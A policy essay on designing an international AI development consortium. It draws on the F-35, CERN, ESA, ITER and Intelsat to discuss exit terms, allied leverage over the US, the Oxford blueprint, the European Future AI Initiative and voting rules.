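The US removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in July 2019. Turkey had been a partner at the lowest of the programme's three levels. It had just received S-400 air defence missiles from Russia, and the US feared that their radars would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey objected that one partner had no right to remove another, but the aircraft meant for Turkey were in the United States, and the US kept them. The US Air Force later bought eight that the manufacturer had built for Turkey.

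Turkey's government says it had paid about $1.4 billion. President Erdoğan asked for the money back, possibly as credit towards older F-16 fighters. *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Turkey also lost its share of the programme's industrial work, an estimated 6–7% of the total and more than 900 components. The Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million on finding new suppliers, and had largely ended the Turkish contracts by 2022.

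Seven years later, Turkey is still trying to return. On 1 December 2026, President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up its Russian S-400 missiles and would get F-35s. Turkey wants its original order of 100 aircraft on the original terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. But Congress has banned the transfer while Turkey has the missiles, and the State Department told Newdick's publication that the US position had not changed. Nobody has announced where the missiles would go.

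Chinese chips or network equipment in a member's data centre could lead to its exclusion from an AI consortium, as buying Russian S-400 missiles led to Turkey's exclusion from the F-35 programme. The treaty could list such equipment in advance and give a member a fixed time to remove it. Turkey had years of warnings before it was excluded, but no agreed way to rejoin afterwards.

### What it costs to replace a partner

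Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within two weeks of the invasion, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new collaborations, but it did not end existing ones. Russia's five-year cooperation agreement with CERN renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. In June 2022 the Council passed a resolution, which required approval by two-thirds of all members, announcing that it intended to let the agreement lapse (CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022)). It confirmed this in December 2023, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024.

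The long wait gave people time to move. About 90 scientists could stay at CERN because they found posts at other institutes, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. Research teams used the time to train colleagues to do the departing Russians' jobs. CERN and its partners had to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment. These are modest sums for an organisation that spends over a billion francs a year.

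CERN excluded people based on their employer rather than their nationality, and said it would continue to work with Russians who had other affiliations (CERN, 2023). An AI laboratory could use the same test, though it would still have to worry about pressure on an employee's family in their home country.

CERN treated JINR, the international physics institute in Dubna, separately from Russia because it had its own agreement. In 2024 the Council decided not to end that agreement, so it renewed for another five years in January 2025. The limits from March 2022 remain, including a ban on new joint projects. JINR said 180 of its staff worked with CERN (*Unity of strong science*). Critics told Physics Today that Russia provides nearly 80% of the institute's budget and 93% of its employees. An AI consortium that shut out a government would also have to decide whether to exclude the companies and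 research bodies that government funds, and would do well to define them in the treaty.

ESA's break with Russia cost it much more, because one mission, the Rosalind Franklin Mars rover, depended on Russian hardware. The rover was due to launch in September 2022 on a Russian rocket and land on a Russian platform. ESA suspended the cooperation in March 2022 and ended it in July. In 2024 it signed a €522 million contract with Thales Alenia Space to build a European lander and complete the mission without Russia. The launch is now planned for 2028.

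Europe could not replace everything itself, so NASA agreed to supply the launch, braking engines and small radioactive heaters. ESA had swapped one foreign supplier for another that might also withdraw. In 2025 the White House proposed cancelling NASA's part, although NASA confirmed its support that November.

CERN could spread the lost Russian work across many institutes, but ESA lost a rocket and a lander that its rover needed. Losing a supplier of chips would be more like losing the lander, because a training run can't proceed without them. A consortium could reduce this risk by never relying on a single member for anything a training run needs, but that would be hard for the most advanced chips, which few countries can make.

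### Leaving early and coming back

The United States left the ITER fusion project before construction began. Its six-year agreement with Europe, Japan and Russia to design the reactor expired in July 1998. The reactor's estimated cost was about $10 billion, and Congress had already cut the American fusion budget. The other three partners extended the agreement, but Congress refused to pay for further work, and American participation ended during the following year.

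The US owed nothing for construction when it left, because no one had yet promised to build the reactor. The remaining partners redesigned it to cost about half as much. In January 2003 President Bush announced that the US would rejoin. It had missed the redesign but returned in time to help negotiate the treaty and the choice of site, and it eventually took on about 9% of the construction cost.

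The final treaty made leaving much more expensive. No member could withdraw in the first ten years, and the host cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction, and if it leaves after the reactor starts operating, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia therefore still had a role in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported.

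A ten-year commitment suits a reactor that takes decades to build. In AI it would cover many generations of models, so a government could hardly know what it was promising. A member could instead commit for the life of one cluster of chips, which might be four years. That would protect the other members' investment for as long as it had much value.

### How a model can disappear overnight

How much a country would lose by leaving an AI consortium depends on how it used the model. A country with its own copy of the weights would miss only the updates and the next model, while one that used the model through a service would lose access to it once the service stopped.

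The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly access can be cut off. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, and Anthropic said access would return on 1 July (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

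For users abroad, this meant 19 days without Fable 5, which Anthropic had released widely only that week. The few customers with access to the more powerful Mythos 5 lost that too, though most customers could still use Anthropic's weaker Claude models. The order made no exception for allies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic said it had received no details of the security concern. A foreign government would have had no text to study and no obvious place to appeal.

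Americans lost access as well, and their complaints may have helped to shorten the shutdown. Foreign users could lose that protection if AI companies start checking nationality, because a company could then cut off foreigners alone, and a later order would meet much less opposition in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

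The order would have been worse for a joint project on American soil, because it could have locked a British or Japanese engineer out of a model that their own government had helped pay for. A host government can also seize a data centre, but the American government did not need to do so to block access. Two weeks later, OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

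### An exit clause for a member with 10%

Suppose a consortium has spent €10 billion, €6 billion of it on chips, and a country that paid €1 billion wants to leave two years later. The founders would need to have agreed in advance what happens to the country's money, licence and staff, and to any model still in training.

Intelsat's method would start with the present value of the assets. If the chips lose their value evenly over four years, they are now worth €3 billion. Suppose the buildings and power equipment are worth another €1 billion, and the consortium has signed contracts that will cost €2 billion.

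| | Whole consortium | Departing member's 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €3 billion | €300 million |
| Buildings and power equipment | €1 billion | €100 million |
| Contracts already signed | −€2 billion | −€200 million |
| Balance | €2 billion | €200 million |

The member would get back €200 million of its €1 billion. Under ESA's rules, it would get nothing back and owe the €200 million for contracts. The calculation gives the finished models no value because the member would keep a licence to use them, and paying it for them as well would compensate it twice.

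**The licence** would cover models that the consortium had approved before the member gave notice. A member that used the central service should keep its access for at least a year after leaving, to give its hospitals and ministries time to switch to something else. A member with its own copy would have to keep accepting inspections and installing security fixes. The consortium could not recover the copy, so it would need another way to enforce these duties, such as paying the €200 million in four yearly instalments of €50 million, each dependent on a satisfactory inspection. This might persuade a government that had grown careless to comply, but not one that wanted to use the model in a war.

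The rules for **staff** could follow CERN's example. People employed directly by the consortium could stay, whatever their nationality. Officials and researchers on loan from the departing country would hand over their work within six months and lose access to new training methods immediately. They would still take home what they already knew, so the consortium could pay them not to join a competing laboratory for a year. By then, much of that knowledge might be out of date.

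**A model in training** is harder to divide. Suppose €500 million of the signed contracts is for finishing one. The departing member could pay its €50 million share and receive the same licence as everyone else once the model had passed its safety tests. Or it could decline, in which case its refund would rise to €250 million and it would have no rights to the model. It should not get a copy of the unfinished weights in either case, because a model three-quarters of the way through training may already be nearly as capable as the final version, and its testing would be incomplete.

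A member that the others shut out would need different terms from one that chose to leave. The treaty could let it stop paying while a restriction lasted, but this would hardly discourage anyone from imposing one. If the member paid €250 million a year, a 19-day shutdown like the one in June would save it about €13 million. A second site outside the host's territory that could take over the service within hours would be worth far more to the member.

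The members would also have to decide who votes on expulsion. A member with a veto, which the US would probably have, could block its own expulsion unless the rules excluded it from the vote. Even with that rule, a host country would still have the chips after being expelled.

ESA's convention requires a host that leaves to compensate the agency for any property lost on its territory, unless the two agree on how the agency can keep using the property. In the example, a host with a 10% share that kept the chips would owe its partners €2.7 billion. The partners would be more likely to collect if the host had deposited the money abroad before the first chips arrived.

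## Why would the US accept limits, and could its allies build without it?

The US government would probably give allies votes over frontier AI only if they offered something it could not get more easily another way. American companies have most of the world's AI compute and can train frontier models without any foreign government's help. MacAskill and Belfield both think the allies still have bargaining power. Allies could offer money, researchers, electricity, legitimacy and a secure supply of chips, and they could withhold chipmaking machines, customers or staff.

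### What the allies could offer

Money is probably the weakest thing the allies can offer the US. In the earlier example of six countries building a $100 billion cluster, the allies would pay $40 billion. That is about 6% of what Winter-Levy estimates the biggest American technology companies are spending on compute this year. Those companies can also raise money from investors who don't ask for a say over safety.

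Electricity is harder to find, but allied countries already supply it without getting votes in return. The Good Lobby, a European non-profit, points to Stargate Norway, a private project for 100,000 AI chips in the Arctic town of Narvik. To trade electricity for influence, governments would have to make permits for large data centres conditional on getting a seat in the consortium. They would also have to stop one another from offering sites on easier terms.

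Allies can offer Washington legitimacy, which no company can provide. A president who feared that other countries would see an American AI project as a threat might value allied approval highly, but one without that fear would have little reason to accept limits in exchange. The allies' best chance of winning limits could therefore come after a serious accident or during a crisis with China, so they would benefit from having draft terms ready.

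### What they could withhold

| Threat | Who could carry it out | How soon the US would feel it | Main cost to the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop exports of advanced lithography machines | The Dutch government | Slowly, as new chip factories fell behind | Lost sales and a dispute with Taiwan and South Korea |
| Close the market to American AI services | The EU or a national government | Quickly, as revenue fell | Its own businesses would lose the tools they use |
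| Bring researchers home | No government directly | Over several years | Salaries and computing to match American laboratories |

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on AI chips. The Netherlands licenses their export, but Washington also has some control over them because they contain American technology, including a light source developed in San Diego. So far the Dutch have used their power to help the US, by refusing to license sales to China. Using it against American AI developers would mean refusing machines to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of those developers' chips. That would first hurt TSMC, a partner that had done nothing wrong, and TSMC could keep producing chips with the machines it already had.

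South Korea could act faster, because every new AI chip needs memory and South Korean companies make most of the advanced kind. But the American company Micron also makes advanced memory, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defence.

Canada's experience suggests how a threat to close a market might go. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks because of a Canadian tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU is a much bigger market and would be harder to pressure. But its companies and public services use American AI and cloud computing every day, and many would ask their governments to give in.

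Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from countries other than the US and China or work in one now. That figure overstates how many of them the allies could count on. It includes a Canadian who has worked in California for 20 years, whom Canada can't order home, and it would include an Indian researcher whether or not India joined the consortium. Citations also accumulate over a career, so the list may miss the younger engineers who run today's training jobs.

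The allies' military dependence on the US weakens all these threats. Germany, Japan and South Korea each host tens of thousands of American troops, and the Netherlands flies F-35s that need American software and parts. In March 2025 the US stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. If an ally threatened the US chip supply, Washington could threaten to withhold military support, which would hurt the ally sooner than losing chips would hurt the US.

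An ally would therefore do better to withhold new contributions than to cut off existing trade. A government loses little by refusing to co-finance the next cluster, so Washington would find that threat easier to believe than a threat to ban exports of lithography machines.

### Why Europe had more leverage in 1964

European governments considered building their own satellite system before they joined Intelsat. In 1963 they set up a joint conference to negotiate with the US as a bloc. But they had no communications satellite ready and no rocket to launch one, so they gave up on a rival system and accepted a minority of the votes in Intelsat, with a fixed date for renegotiation. Their joint rocket, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit, and they cancelled it in 1973.

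Europe got those terms despite having a weak alternative because the US needed its cooperation. A telephone call needs equipment at both ends, so an American satellite over the Atlantic was of little use without European ground stations and telephone networks to connect to.

A frontier model has no such need, because it can write software or design drugs in an American data centre even if no other country uses it. Foreign customers bring in revenue, but American companies could build the model without them. Allies today control more important parts of the supply chain than Europe did in 1964, yet they may find it harder to get a blocking vote.

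### What Washington wants in 2026

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. He was speaking about worldwide governance, which does not rule out an agreement among a small group of allies. But the president had just ordered the US out of dozens of international bodies, and the June order against Anthropic made no exception for allies.

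The US wants allied cooperation, but on its own terms. A presidential order of July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia signed. Neither gives allies a vote on how American companies train or release models. Both are closest to the second group of consortium proposals, in which the US leads and its partners supply inputs in exchange for access.

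This makes an American-led consortium with binding votes unlikely for now. A later administration might think differently, particularly if the US ran short of electricity or lost its lead. Until then, the allies can settle for contractual access or try to build something themselves. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued for building at a Paris conference in December 2026. She said both the US and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*).

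### The Oxford blueprint

The fullest argument for building without the US is the November 2025 memo that Abecassis and colleagues published with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to invent modern AI. They argue that a country without its own frontier models must either use American or Chinese models and risk losing access to them, or limit its use of AI and fall behind.

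The memo compares a joint project with three alternatives for a country: buying access to closed models, adapting open ones, or supporting a national company. It finds that buying access leaves a country open to being cut off, open models trail the frontier, and national companies duplicate each other's costs. Only the joint project rates well on capability, sovereignty and affordability. These ratings are the memo's own, and the one for capability assumes that the project would succeed.

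They suggest five design features:

- The partnership would have a few main sites, fewer than its number of members, so that enough good researchers worked side by side. Some of the computing could be spread more widely.
- Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff, and would share the benefits through licences. Countries could join at different levels.
- It would commit to responsible development, partly to attract researchers who distrust secretive companies.
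- Governments would oversee the work, but appointed managers would have the freedom to act quickly.
- It would bet on new methods, with many small experiments and a few large training runs.

The fourth feature is a result that the members of any joint venture would want, but the memo gives no voting rule to produce it and leaves such choices to the founders. That may help governments support the general idea, but Intelsat and Airbus show that they would then spend much of their time arguing over what the memo leaves out.

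By the memo's own account, the partnership could not match American or Chinese spending in the short term and would probably need much more investment to keep up. The plan covers the computing needed to train models but not to run them for the public, and it depends on a continued supply of American chips.

The paper adds that the money would not be wasted if the partnership fell short of the frontier, because members would still have better data, more skilled engineers and public servants who knew how to use AI. That is fair, but governments could get most of those benefits from a smaller project without promising a frontier model.

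### Do the cost projections still hold?

The memo's projection of $6.6 billion for a leading training run in 2028 assumes that costs grow 2.4-fold a year. *Frontier AI initiative*, by CFG, the Brussels think tank behind the plan for a European laboratory, uses a rate of 3.5-fold for the cost of developing frontier models. At that rate, the memo's 2025 figure of $480 million would grow to $20.6 billion in 2028, about three times the memo's projection. The memo warns that the method behind its figures has significant limitations.

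Spending on hardware has also risen quickly. The memo reported that American companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Winter-Levy's estimate for 2026 is about $670 billion, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same spending.

The memo's projection that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 already looks too low. Companies are now building data centres that draw about a gigawatt, and by common industry estimates each costs $30 billion or more, including the chips. A company may use such a site for many purposes besides one training run, but a partnership that budgeted around $5.7 billion would still have far less computing than its competitors.

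Europe's planned computing is running late as well. The memo relied on five "gigafactories", very large public-private data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027. The Good Lobby's timetable had bids closing on 12 November 2026, decisions in early 2027 and construction starting that year. Some sites might open in 2027, but almost certainly not all five. The EU now aims for seven, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, and 18 member states have agreed to buy equipment jointly.

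If five sites did get 100,000 chips each, their 500,000 chips would be about 3% of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, or more if the chips are newer than the H100. The partnership would also have to share these machines with the startups, universities and public agencies they are meant to serve.

Other middle powers could add to this. Canada's researchers and startups recently gained access to Jupiter in Germany and the EU's other supercomputers. Europe and Canada together still can't match the giant American data centres (Loupia, 2026, *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*). But the deal shows that countries can share computing without first agreeing on votes.

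### The free alternative

A partnership would also have to compete with models that anyone can download. The memo puts the gap between open and closed models at about three months on some abilities, though its comparison table gives more than six months. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones.

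If a partnership spent tens of billions of euros and ended up six months behind the frontier, its members could download a better model for free. They would have to pay to run either model.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that countries can't count on developers to keep releasing open models. Developers may attach conditions to their licences, and governments may stop the release of models that could help someone build a weapon. The best open models are Chinese, so a European defence ministry might also worry about hidden flaws. But a copy a country has already downloaded will keep working, and would give it some protection while it built its own model.

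The case for a partnership therefore depends less on today's gap than on what happens if open releases stop. Governments could treat the partnership as insurance against that. If releases stopped, a team with the skills and chips to train large models would be useful even if its own model was usually second-best. This would cost much less than trying to lead, but the team would need to train real models regularly to keep its skills.

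### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland took a first step by launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They are pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

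Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion for EFAI and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. An EU envoy said on 30 November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)). On that timetable, the laboratory would open with five to 14 months left to catch up.

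EFAI resembles an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a public-private, non-profit "Frontier AI Initiative", which CFG said was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI grew out of that plan, it is most of a year late.

The budget is small for a frontier laboratory. One billion euros is about 3% of what Petropoulos and colleagues want for their laboratory's first three years, and would pay for about a sixth of the leading training run that the Oxford memo projects for 2028. The private money comes to €160 million a year.

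The public computing may be worth more. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. That equals about 11,400 chips running non-stop all year, or half as many as Jupiter has. If these were chips like Nvidia's H100, working at 40% of their top speed on a single model, a year's allowance would supply about seven times the computing that Belfield gives for GPT-4, a 2023 model. In practice, many research teams would share it.

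EFAI is therefore better suited to betting on new methods, the memo's fifth feature, than to building a larger version of what American companies have. One good idea could help it more than another 10,000 chips would. Le Fil IA mentions new designs such as models of the physical world.

But the laboratory is supposed to be open, and that could work against the founders' goal of European independence. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the models that led to ChatGPT. If EFAI published a similar breakthrough, American companies could try it on far more chips within weeks. The founders could delay publication or keep some results secret, but they would lose some of the researchers who came because the laboratory was open.

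Non-profit status only means EFAI can't pay out profits to its backers. It could still be an association, a foundation or an EU body. For their own laboratory, Petropoulos and colleagues favour a Joint Undertaking, a public-private body that the EU can set up under Article 187 of its main operating treaty. They cite a legal analysis that found this form flexible enough to work like a startup while staying accountable. EuroHPC, which runs the EU's supercomputers, is already a Joint Undertaking.

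Beyond the legal form, a member government would need to know whether its vote depends on what it pays, whether private backers get votes, and who owns an invention that one country's researchers make on another country's machines. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that EFAI has an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS. A seat on such a committee lets Poland offer advice but would not normally let it block decisions.

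Ownership could become the most difficult of these. The earlier plan was to hand successful projects to new companies once private investors could take over. If one of those companies became valuable, each of the seven governments might want it based in its own country. An American company might also offer to buy it. Requiring the governments' consent to such a sale would protect their investment but make the company less attractive to private investors.

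### What the sceptics say

Critics of a joint project disagree about what to do instead. One of them, the policy analyst Anton Leicht, emphasises the cost of a serious attempt. Governments would have to find tens of billions of euros while also paying for rearmament and pensions, and keep paying as each model became outdated. A half-funded project could be the worst choice, because it would use up money and researchers without producing a model that anyone preferred to an American one. This criticism applies to EFAI's present budget if its backers expect it to reach the frontier, but not if they judge it as a research laboratory.

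The other possibility is to bargain for better access to American models. The economist Cristina Caffarra attacks that idea in an October 2026 essay, *Middle Power Leverage is Vassalage with Better Branding*, because she objects to relying on American laboratories at all. The events of June 2026 support her on one point, that a contract with an American company is worth little if the US government can order the company to stop serving foreigners. But the government could also stop the sale of chips, so a European project would reduce the dependence without ending it.

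Researchers at the Brookings Institution argue for partial capacity, in which a country builds the parts of the AI system it most needs and relies on partners for the rest. For a middle power, this might mean owning enough chips to run models for hospitals and the armed forces, and employing people who can test and adapt those models. A country could build much of this alone within a few years, and it would be worth having even if no consortium followed.

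These positions can be combined. A country that can run open models at home has less to lose if talks with Washington fail, so it can ask for more. Europe did something similar in space by building its own Ariane rocket, which freed it from American launch conditions.

### Voting when no member dominates

Without the United States, no country would pay half the cost, so the templates' voting rules would work differently. Suppose the seven EFAI countries paid for a project roughly in proportion to their national incomes. The table shows each country's share of voting power, measured with the Banzhaf index as in the earlier six-country example.

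| Country | Share of payments | Power with a majority of weighted votes | Power with two-thirds of weighted votes | Power with one vote each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 37% | 39% | 41% | 14% |
| France | 24% | 22% | 25% | 14% |
| Italy | 19% | 22% | 13% | 14% |
| Netherlands | 10% | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| Poland | 7% | 7% | 6% | 14% |
| Finland | 2% | 1% | 1% | 14% |
| Luxembourg | 1% | 1% | 1% | 14% |

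With the US in the group, a simple majority of weighted votes gave it all the power. Without the US, the same rule gives each country power roughly in proportion to its financial contribution. To pass anything, Germany needs the support of at least France or Italy, or of the Netherlands and Poland together.

Intelsat's formula required the largest member's votes plus 12.5. That would be 49.5 out of 100 here, so a proposal could pass with less than half of the votes, as it could whenever the largest member has under 37.5%. The founders would need to also require at least half of the votes, or drop the formula, which Intelsat designed to restrain a dominant member.

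A two-thirds rule would create a new problem, because Germany could block a decision alone with its 37% share. Equal votes would worry the large countries more. The Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg would have four of the seven votes while paying 20% of the cost, so they could approve a budget that the other three opposed.

Requiring a simple majority of both the money and the members would avoid all these problems. Germany and France could not decide alone, the four smallest payers could not spend the others' money, and no country would have a veto. That seems a better rule for budgets and training runs than the two-thirds requirements meant for a group that includes the US. Members might still want a higher threshold for releasing model weights.

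The US would keep some power over the project from outside. It could refuse export licences for the next generation of chips, whatever the members decided. Chips already installed in Europe would still work until they wore out, so the members would have good reason to buy early and stock spares.
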